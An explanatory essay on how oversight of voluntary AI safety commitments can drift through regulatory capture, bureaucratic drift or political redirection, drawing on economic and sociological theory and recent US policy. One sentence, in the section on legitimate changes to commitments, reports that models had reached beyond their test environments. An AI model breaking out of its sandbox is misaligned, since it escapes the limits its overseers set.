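# Regulatory capture and goal drift in the oversight of AI safety commitments

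## What are AI safety commitments, and how can their oversight go wrong?

An AI safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to a government about how it will test, secure or restrict its models, or what it will disclose about them. Most of these promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments began seeking them in 2023, when few laws covered such systems, and in late 2026 the United States still relies on them. Some are a page of principles that company heads sign at a summit or in the White House. Others are working agreements that allow a public laboratory to test a model before customers can use it.

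The overseer is the public body that follows up on such a promise by administering the commitment, testing the models or asking whether the company has kept its word. It may or may not have legal powers. Goal drift is any gap that opens over time between a programme's stated goal and what the programme does, whatever the cause. The best-known cause is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry, by its own action, repeatedly turns oversight away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics of a disappointing agency can easily call it captured before anyone has shown that the industry did anything. Other causes produce the same result, and much of the difficulty lies in telling them apart.

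### The main commitments

The table lists the main commitments as they stood in December 2026. CAISI is the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and has formally been called CAISSI since 2026.

| Commitment | Signatories | Promised conduct | Overseer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more in September | Security testing before release, protection of model weights, sharing of information on risks, public reports on capabilities and limits | None named | None |
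| British testing promises, November 2023 | Four major developers | Access for government testers before release | AI Safety Institute (AI Security Institute since 2025) | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | A published safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk | None named | None |
| US testing agreements, August 2024 and May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic; then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access for evaluation before and after release, joint research | CAISI | Agreements that companies enter by choice |
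| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | Transparency, respect for copyright and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Optional to sign, but a way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | None named | None |

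Half of these commitments had no named overseer. In the White House fact sheet of July 2023, preserved as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, seven companies promise testing "carried out in part by independent experts". They also promise to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from theft. The administration undertook to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and to pursue legislation. O'Brien and Miller pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the signatories meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years after the fact sheet, Congress was still considering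 a bill on similar issues, the FRONTIER Act, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The Seoul signatories made stronger written commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which they undertake to define the level at which a model's risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the document. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, and the signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Samsung from South Korea. No single government could have overseen them all, even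 before more companies were added to the list on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page.

In a testing agreement, the company's promise is to let an overseer test its models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI reached such agreements with the American centre in August 2024. NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced three more in May 2026. Its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40 and added that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A tester with that access learns far more than a reader of company reports, but still only what the company agrees to show. Britain encountered this limit early. Four developers agreed at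 the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The Accord returns to the model of 2023. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements; President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. By 8 November, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The nearest thing to an overseer is a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that its members adopted a charter in mid-October and commissioned a report on AI risk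 from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. On 3 December, task force members met the signatories and set some first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Crowell & Moring list four officials as the task force's leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

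### What one clause leaves undecided

Texts like these are short, and every signatory had to be willing to sign every word. The result is wording that an overseer has to finish. Take the third layer of the Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This looks clear enough until someone has to decide whether a company has complied. That person would have to settle at least the following:

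- What the auditor must be independent of. The company presumably picks and pays the auditor. Does it matter if the auditor also sells the company advice, employs its former staff, or needs its goodwill to get at the next model? California adopted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring point out. The Accord has no counterpart.
- Whether the job is an audit or an evaluation. An auditor in the ordinary sense checks records and procedures against a standard, while an evaluator runs the model and watches what it does. Because of the "or", a company may choose.
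- Whose intention counts. This may be the widest gap of all. The company designs the controls, so on a plain reading "as intended" means as the company intended, and a feeble control that works exactly as designed passes.
- What standard applies. The Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. The signatories are to meet regularly and set standards themselves.
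- Which models the auditor sees, and how much of them. Does the assessment cover models that a company uses only in-house? Does the auditor get the logs, or a version without safeguards, as CAISI often does?
- How often the assessment takes place, and whether it has to come before a release.
- Who reads the findings. Under the fourth layer a committee of the company's own board receives them. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.
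- What follows a bad finding. The board committee is to ensure that the company fixes the problem, by no particular date and with no duty to hold back the model in the meantime.

An overseer that answered each of these questions generously would run a very different programme from one that answered them strictly, even with the Accord's text unchanged. Paraphrase can already shift the meaning. In the White House statement on the December meeting, as CNA quotes it, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This omits the word "independent" and the evaluator, but monitoring a model's safety is a bigger task than checking whether a company's controls work as intended. The statement does not amend the Accord, and the wording is quite possibly loose drafting, but a later official might treat it as the definition.

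Loose wording can be defended in good faith, since a test fixed in 2023 would be of little use against the models of 2026. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, citing the evolving state of the science, and promised to explain any change in public. A statute would not remove the problem either. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could ship anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep pace.

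The Accord is public, but the administration would not comment on any plans to release a separate framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, which it had finished by 1 August 2026, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* at that point. Outsiders cannot measure drift from the framework's goals unless they can read them.

### Four reasons why oversight departs from its goal

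In an invented case, a country sets up an institute to test frontier models, "so that the public knows what these systems can do". The institute posts its results on its website for two years, then stops, and nobody gives a reason. The testing continues and the mission statement stays the same.

The silence alone is almost worthless as evidence, because capture, bureaucratic drift, political redirection, and a justified update based on better knowledge of the risks would all produce the same silence. To choose among these explanations, an investigator needs facts that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others.

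Suppose emails show two developers warning the institute that they will stop sending it models early if it keeps publishing, and the institute's last post dates from the month before those emails. That is good evidence of capture. The evidence is stronger if the institute had already softened its wording at the same companies' request, because capture means repeatedly favoring the industry, and a single concession might be ordinary give and take. The developers' gain from the silence is much weaker evidence, because industries benefit from many decisions they did not influence. Cultural capture is the hardest kind to establish because it works through shared outlook, status and social ties, without any payment or threat. In that case there would be no email, because the institute's staff would have come to share their company friends' feeling that publishing is unhelpful. An investigator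 could still check whether the staff with the closest ties to the companies were the ones who argued for silence.

Bureaucratic drift is goal drift that arises because an agency carries out a mandate according to its own preferences. In this version, the institute stopped publishing without any company asking it to. Publication was slow and required lengthy legal review, and one wrong result had embarrassed the director, while ministries were grateful for private briefings. The minutes of internal meetings would show discussion of workload and reputation. Stronger evidence of drift would be that the institute also withheld good results, because a captured institute would have no reason to suppress results that developers wanted published. In goal displacement, which is closely related, a means, a procedure or a measured target replaces an organisation's purpose. If the ministry judges the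 institute by the number of tests it completes, and published reports don't add to that number, the institute will tend to stop publishing them without anyone having decided to.

Political redirection, a change of goal ordered by elected leaders or their appointees, usually leaves more written evidence, such as a directive, a rewritten mandate, the appointment of a new director, or a deleted budget line. It should follow a change of government or minister, and other agencies under the same minister should have become less vocal too. However, the companies may have influenced the change by lobbying the minister. A search of the institute's own files would miss this, but ministerial diaries and lobbying registers could show it.

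Finally, the institute may have been right, perhaps because a published result had shown attackers which safeguards failed and how. An honest update of this kind should come with a written reason that cites a specific finding, and it should go no further than that reason requires. The institute would withhold the details of the attack but still publish the grade, or would send the full report to a parliamentary committee, and it would apply the same rule to every developer. A captured institute would also cite security, so the claim is weak evidence until an outsider with clearance can check it.

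Commitments can change for good reasons, so not every departure from the original text is decay. The White House promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* records that the administration rewrote the scope for the September round to compare new models with the company's own most advanced model instead. This closed a gap in the July wording, under which a developer that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing new models that the promises didn't cover. Mascellino writes that the Accord's promise that models will not hack into systems also followed a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments.

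In practice these causes mix, and underfunding can look like any of them, because an institute without enough staff also stops writing reports. CAISI is a close parallel to the invented case, and the evidence does not settle the cause there. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that, according to two unnamed former officials, the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that findings would be toned down in deference to the industry. But Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August, so a recent request can hardly have stopped them. The centre also had only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money and support, which does not fit well with a simple account of capture.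 CAISI also had not gone completely silent, since *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes guidance on AI incidents that CAISI issued jointly with two security agencies on 16 October.

### Why the cause matters

A reformer who misjudges the cause will probably apply the wrong remedy. The usual remedy for capture is to cut the channel of influence, for instance by limiting job moves between the institute and the companies, or by making access to models a legal duty so that no developer can threaten to withdraw it. These measures don't help when the institute's own managers find publication tiresome. In that case, a legislature can write publication into the mandate and ask for the reports every year. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Shielding the institute from ministers makes redirection harder but bureaucratic drift easier, because fewer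 outsiders can correct the managers. Keeping its staff away from the companies may deprive it of the technical knowledge that made its tests useful. If the change was a sound response to a new risk, reformers should keep it and put the reasons on the record.

Political redirection also differs from the other causes in that it may be entirely legitimate. People vote for governments partly so that agencies will change course. NIST announced publicly that CAISI's earlier testing agreements had new terms to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme. Someone who preferred the old goal can argue and vote for it. Calling the change capture would require evidence that the companies secured those directives. The claim to legitimacy is weaker when an order conflicts with a statute or is not announced. An informal request of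 the kind the two former officials described gives Congress and voters nothing to approve or reject, even if everyone involved means well.

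## Why would an agency come to favour the industry it oversees?

Theory helps to explain why firms would try to capture the agency that regulates them, and why they often succeed even when they opposed the law that created it. It cannot prove that an industry has captured a particular agency.

An early explanation, from *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955), is that agencies grow closer to industry as they age. The book studied American bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, and described a life cycle of four periods. During gestation, reformers campaign for years and win only a vague compromise statute. In its youth, the commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces the industry's best lawyers just as the public, believing the problem solved, loses interest. In maturity, it learns to get along with the industry,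 the one group that still attends every hearing. In old age, it mostly defends existing arrangements, until a scandal starts the process again.

In the life-cycle account, an ageing agency comes to favour its industry because outside attention fades, which requires no bribery. But ageing is a metaphor, and some agencies recover. Weingast (1978) proposed that an agency serves whichever groups currently reward legislators at elections, so a captured agency can recover once the mass public cares about the issue again. His tentative test, based on how Congress sets agency budgets, provided evidence against the life cycle.

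*The Regulatory Process*, a 1961 article by Bernstein, argues that when an agency exists to protect health and safety, its idea of the public interest and the firm's idea of its business interest tend to merge: "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor or market an unsafe vaccine." When the technology is new and changing fast, the line between regulating and promoting it may vanish. Firms do want to avoid accidents, but a firm that would bear only part of the damage will want less safety than the public does, and an agency that no longer sees two separate interests is badly placed to notice the difference.

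### Five firms against 100 million people

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why the public stays away. People enjoy the gains of a successful campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it, and this free-rider problem gets worse as a group grows.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms 20 million dollars each and bring 100 million people 2 dollars each. The costs total 100 million dollars and the benefits 200 million, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a lobbying campaign costing 6 million dollars would block it. One firm could pay for the entire campaign, with no help from the other four, and still come out 14 million dollars ahead. A counter-campaign of the same size would cost each citizen only 6 cents, but someone would have to find 100 million people and collect the money, and each of them could reason that the campaign will succeed or fail without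 their 6 cents. Even learning that the rule exists probably takes time worth more than the 2 dollars each person would gain.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they manage this by offering benefits that only members receive, such as insurance or a trade journal, or by compelling members to pay.

According to ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the economist George Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers would be better at this kind of collective action. In 1971 Stigler claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, an industry trades with a political party for favourable regulation. The party needs votes and resources, and the industry can supply both through campaign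 money, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and efforts to persuade other voters. In return the industry rarely asks for cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share, so it prefers that the state keep newcomers out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these three variables accounted for half of the variation in limits among 48 states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the result for roads was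 too weak to tell from chance (a t-value of 1.15), although Stigler called all three variables significant. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are a clearer example. Both states capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, a difference that is hard to explain by concern for the roads.

Stigler's other test came out worse. He examined whether states had licensed 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers, earlier where the occupation was larger or more urban. Over half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture was the most promising theory available, but saw significant weaknesses in both the reasoning and the evidence. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth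 anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's faults. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture".

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and reached a milder conclusion. His regulator wants the largest possible majority, M, where

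M = n × f − (N − n) × h.

Here n is the number of voters who benefit, f is the chance that one of them supports the regulator, N is the total number of voters, and h is the chance that someone who pays for the benefit turns against the regulator. As Olson argued, both chances are low when each person has little at stake. A bigger transfer to the winners raises both f and h, so the regulator stops increasing the transfer when one more dollar would lose as much support as it wins.

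A regulator who loses votes when customers lose money would stop short of giving the industry everything it wants. For example, a firm with no running costs might sell 15 million units at 5 dollars and lose a million sales for each dollar it adds to the price. Raising the price from 5 to 6 dollars adds 9 million dollars to its profit and costs its customers 14.5 million. Going from 9 to 10 dollars adds only 1 million and still costs them 10.5 million. Left alone, the firm would charge 10 dollars, but the regulator would keep the price lower. Peltzman concluded that siding entirely with producers makes sense only if consumers offer no opposition at the margin. He also expected regulation to tilt towards producers in slumps and towards consumers in booms. On this view, how much an agency favours its industry can change while the law stays the same.

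Strict rules can also benefit an industry's leading firms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later observed that even health and safety rules that do good on balance can weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market. An investigator who looks only for lax rules will miss this kind of influence.

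### The official who knows something the government does not

In Peltzman's model, politicians know everything their officials know. Yet legislatures set up agencies largely because they lack the time and skill to find things out for themselves, so an agency often has information that a firm would reward it for withholding. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper that became a journal article in 1991, models this gap with a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress doesn't, so it tends to overpay a low-cost firm that poses as a high-cost one. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs, and the firm knows when it has. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide it and report that it found nothing.

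A failed safety test fits the same pattern. Say that hiding the result is worth 100 to the firm, and that each unit the firm spends on favours is worth 0.4 to the official. The rest is lost, because a good dinner is worth less than its price in cash, because favours carry legal risk, and because most officials feel some discomfort about taking them. The firm will spend up to 100, which gives the official at most 40. Honesty therefore has to be worth at least 40 to the official, whether through pay, promotion, pride or fear of being caught. In general:

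value of honesty to the official ≥ stake × share of each favour that reaches the official.

Suppose the stake grows tenfold, to 1,000, while the official, the office and the law stay the same. The expected loss needed to keep the official honest rises from 40 to 400. A one-in-five chance of being caught concealing something and losing a job worth 200 is an expected loss of 40, just enough for the smaller stake. With the larger stake, even certain detection would not be enough, because the official would lose only 200. Safeguards that worked for years can therefore fail because the industry has become more valuable, even if no one's character has declined.

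A government can guard against capture by rewarding honesty more, making favours harder to deliver, or reducing what the firm gains from concealment. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress pays the agency extra for reporting proof. It also gives the firm a weaker incentive to lower its costs, which reduces the gain from concealment but makes the firm less efficient. No bribes occur in the model because these measures make them not worth paying. The threat of capture still does harm by leading Congress to adopt less efficient rules, so the absence of scandal proves little about whether the threat is real.

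Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes to regulators uncommon and give more weight to the hope of a later job in the industry and to personal friendships. They also mention that a firm may refrain from criticising the agency in public, which appeals to directors who want to avoid controversy.

In this model, only a group that wants information hidden has power over the agency. Consumers who want the truth to come out have none, however well they organise. Environmentalists who want the firm to produce less may have power, because output is lower when Congress is poorly informed, and their influence can leave the firm richer. Adding a second pressure group to balance the first could therefore make oversight worse.

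One limit of the model is that it assumes Congress serves the public, which the paper calls an oversimplification. Another is that it takes as given how hard the agency looks for evidence. This second assumption matters a great deal for safety testing, because an official who never orders a test that could produce awkward results has no findings to hide.

### Influence without a bargain

An official might fail to order the test even without expecting a favour in return. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2013) describes three ways regulators came to accept so much of Wall Street's outlook before 2008. Regulators give more credit to people they see as members of their own group, such as fellow economists who believe in markets. They defer to people of higher standing, who can include bankers with more money, better degrees and a reputation for brilliance. They also dislike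 disappointing people they will soon meet again. These influences would matter little if regulators could check every claim, but when the evidence is thin or highly technical, they have to judge partly by who is speaking.

The theory that regulators absorb an industry's views through social contact is plausible, but regulators may also agree with the industry because they found its arguments convincing. In 2006, many academics who didn't socialise with bankers also thought that markets would regulate themselves.

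Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how an industry can sway an agency by overloading it with information, even if the agency has no sympathy for the industry. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook a serious one. The law does not limit how much anyone may send. A firm that fears a rule therefore has reason to submit thousands of pages of technical objections, each of which may be accurate. The agency's staff spend months answering them. Public interest groups can't afford experts to read them and drop out, leaving the agency to work out the rule with the industry.

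*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 American rules on toxic air pollutants and counted the recorded contacts with the agency before it published each proposal. Industry averaged about 84 contacts per rule, and public interest groups fewer than one. This imbalance does not prove that the rules were wrong, and industry held much of the data the agency needed.

### Does the revolving door make officials soft?

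The revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseer and its industry, is the easiest channel for outsiders to observe because careers can be traced in public sources. An official who hopes for a job in the industry might go easy on a future employer, or might be exceptionally tough to show off the skills that employers pay for, and researchers have found both.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether to grant patents. Many later join law firms that file patent applications. It compared how each examiner treated their future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Grant rates for the future employer were roughly 10 percentage points higher. Much of the leniency extended to firms that might have hired the examiner but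 did not, which makes friendship with one firm a less likely explanation. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the commission recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. On the whole, lawyers who later moved to private practice had been tougher than their colleagues, although one subgroup showed signs of leniency.

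The two findings may differ because future employers could see different things and wanted different things. A law firm can watch a trial lawyer in court and wants someone who wins. A patent examiner makes hundreds of routine decisions that nobody else reads closely, and the firm seeking the patent benefits directly from each generous one. This explanation is a guess, since neither study tested it, and neither could assign people to careers at random. If it is right, capture is a greater concern at an agency whose staff work on confidential tests than at one whose staff argue in open court.

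Employers may also be buying access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator earned about 24 per cent less once that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not suddenly changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. This is evidence of what a contact is worth, but it is little help in judging whether the senator's decisions changed.

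### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and commentators have for decades been too quick to allege capture. Under their standard, an accuser must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough for an opponent to refute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

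Stigler's truck regressions would not meet this standard. They show that the weight limits matched the interests of farmers and railways, but heavy trucks did damage roads, and Stigler did not say what a fair limit would have been. Cultural capture also fits the standard poorly, because a shared outlook may develop without anyone at the company intending it. An accuser would at least need to find something the industry did on purpose, such as paying for the conferences where the outlook spread.

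Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the scheme were abolished or replaced. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures should seldom write laws for particular technologies, partly because of the risk that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. This is a good argument if the capture he expects is strong, but if it is weak, a flawed law may still be better than none.

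Suppose a city used to inspect its lifts every year and now inspects them every third year. Yearly inspections cost building owners 10 million dollars a year and prevented harm worth 30 million, a net gain of 20 million. Inspections every third year cost 4 million a year and prevent harm worth 12 million, a net gain of 8 million. On these figures, the public has lost 12 million a year and the owners have saved 6 million, which satisfies the first two parts of the standard until someone challenges the figures. An owner might show that modern lifts rarely fail, so that yearly inspections would prevent only 14 million of harm and the new schedule prevents 11 million. The change would then have been right, because it would have raised the net gain from 4 million to 7 million.

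If the original figures are correct, the accuser still has to connect the owners to the decision. A draft of the new rule in the owners' files, dated before the city's own draft, would be strong evidence. A cut in the inspection budget the same year would suggest another explanation, because the city might have had too few inspectors for the old schedule whatever the owners wanted. An investigator should also check whether fines and exemptions favoured the owners.

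If all of that is true, the capture is weak, because the public still gains 8 million a year from the inspections. Suppose the same owners then obtain a rule that only maintenance companies they control may inspect lifts, which costs tenants an extra 15 million a year. The scheme now leaves the public with a net loss of 7 million a year, so the capture is strong. Abolishing inspections would recover that 7 million. Going back to yearly inspections by independent inspectors would leave the public 27 million a year better off.

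## How does an agency's goal change when its mandate does not?

The city's lift inspectors might also have gone from yearly visits to one every three years without any owner wanting it. Perhaps a new form doubled the length of each visit, the staff filled it in faithfully, and nobody checked how many lifts were unsafe. Sociologists described this kind of change decades before Stigler wrote about industries acquiring their regulators.

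Merton (1940), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, argued that every large office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and promotes those who do. Officials then come to feel that following the rules is the point of the job, and they apply them even when this defeats the rules' purpose. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship, with an American expedition, to a base called Little America. The bureau reasoned that it had no authority to treat the base as American soil.

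No one had lobbied the bureau, and its legal reasoning was respectable. This is a nearly pure case of goal displacement. But Merton's account is better at explaining why officials fail to change than why they change, and it does little to help predict which rules officials will come to treat as ends in themselves.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its friends

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick studied an agency that did change. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to develop a whole river basin in one of the poorest parts of the United States. It was to build dams for flood control, shipping and electricity, make fertiliser, and plan for the welfare of the basin's residents. Private power companies fought it from the start, so it needed allies. It promised to work through the valley's institutions, and called this the grass-roots approach.

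In practice the authority handed most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which kept an adviser in almost every county. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that spoke mainly for better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means that an organisation brings outsiders into its policymaking to remove a threat to its existence. Harcourt Morgan, one of the authority's three directors, was a former college president. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes him as reluctant to help tenants, small landowners and black farmers through programmes that might provoke large landowners and white racists.

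The colleges ran the fertiliser trials largely with established farmers and left out the black agricultural colleges. The authority sided with its new partners against other federal agencies, including one that lent money to poor tenants. It also gave up its early policy of buying a broad strip of land around each reservoir for public use, because the college men disliked public land ownership. Congress had not ordered any of this. In return for these concessions, the farm groups defended the authority's electricity programme in Washington.

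This comes close to capture, but the Farm Bureau was not an industry that the authority regulated, and the authority itself sought the alliance. An agency with strong enemies and weak legal backing has the most reason to make such a bargain, and the managers of a voluntary programme, who must keep their members from leaving, face a similar temptation. Selznick studied a single case, so he could not show what would have happened without the bargain. The authority might have kept its promises to tenant farmers and lost its dams. The local support did not last either. American Heritage reported that by the 1970s, farmers, electricity customers and owners of strip-mined land across the region were in revolt against the authority.

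### What the staff can actually do

"The welfare of the valley" is also too vague to guide an employee's daily work. Wilson (1989) argued in *Bureaucracy* that when goals are this vague, staff settle on the tasks that their training, tools and circumstances make feasible, and those tasks come to define the agency. Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, founded in 1970, to protect both the safety and the health of American workers. The agency found safety much easier, because an inspector can see a missing guard rail in an afternoon, whereas a chemical may cause cancer fifteen years after a worker breathed it, when the worker may have changed jobs several times.

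Wilson also sorted agencies by what their managers can observe. In some, managers can see what the staff do but not whether it works. The standard example is a peacetime army. He expected correct procedure to matter more than results in those agencies. A body that exists to prevent rare disasters is in much the same position, since a year without a disaster looks the same whether its tests were good or useless.

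*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) examines teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have more cases than they have time for and considerable freedom in how to handle each one. They cope by inventing routines, such as sorting people quickly into types or concentrating on the cases most likely to turn out well. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively are the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Policy can therefore change while the written rules stay the same, and a minister who reads only the rules will not notice.

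### An agency that can't be corrected

So far the staff have not been defying anyone. But suppose an agency prefers a different policy from the one in its statute. The politicians who oversee it can see what it is doing and can pass a new law, so why don't they stop it?

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) answers this question with a spatial model, which represents each person's preferred policy as a point and assumes that everyone wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their own point. In a simple example with invented numbers, a single line measures the strictness of safety testing from 0 to 10. The legislature wants 8 and the president wants 4, so they compromise on a law that requires 6. The agency prefers 3.

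Now the agency runs the programme at 4. The legislature passes a bill to restore 6. The president once agreed to 6 but prefers 4, and vetoes the bill. (The model does not include veto overrides, which require two-thirds of both houses.) The agency can choose any level from 4 to 8 without being reversed, because any move away from 6 within that range brings the programme closer to what either the president or the legislature wants, and that side will block the correction.

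The agency loses this protection if it goes below 4. If it chose its own favourite, 3, both the legislature and the president would want more strictness. The president, who prefers 4, would accept anything up to 5, because 5 is as close to 4 as 3 is. The two would therefore agree on a new law between 4 and 5, so the agency does better by stopping at 4.

Better monitoring would not have helped, because the legislature in this example sees everything and still can't act. Even a successful correction doesn't restore the original deal. Once the agency has gone to 3, the most the legislature can recover is 5, because it has to bargain from the position the agency created. McCubbins and colleagues make the same point using an example with three legislators and two dimensions of policy. When the agency in their example departs from the original deal, it breaks up the majority that passed the law,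 and the committee member who drafts the correction finds a better deal with a different colleague.

The president also has an advantage that the line leaves out, which is the power to appoint the heads of agencies and, in much of the executive branch, to dismiss them at will. An agency that prefers 3 can therefore soon have a director who prefers 4.

The model covers a single round, and McCubbins and colleagues concede that repeated dealings allow more complicated patterns. A president who needs the legislature's help next month may sign a bill that he dislikes today. Real agencies may also be more obedient than the model implies. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (*Regulation*, 1982), Weingast and Moran used the Federal Trade Commission as a case to dispute the belief that agencies largely escape congressional control. People who hold that belief cite how rarely Congress holds oversight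 hearings and how little its members seem to know about agencies. But an agency that knows what Congress would punish, and avoids doing it, gives Congress no reason to hold a hearing, so a lack of hearings is as consistent with complete control as with none.

### When there is no statute

With a voluntary commitment, the position at 6 is only a promise, not a law, and the overseer takes orders from the president. In the example, the overseer again ends up at 4, this time because the president tells it to. Its own preference for 3 matters only when the president isn't paying attention.

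The difference appears when the president changes. If the next president wants 1, an overseer without a statute can move to 1 the same day. With a statute and a director whom the president could not dismiss, the agency would move to 3, its own preference. It would stay there because 3 now lies between what the president and the legislature want, so each would block the other from moving it. This simple version omits the possibility that someone could ask a court to enforce the 6. Outsiders usually have no legal basis to sue over a bare promise to a government.

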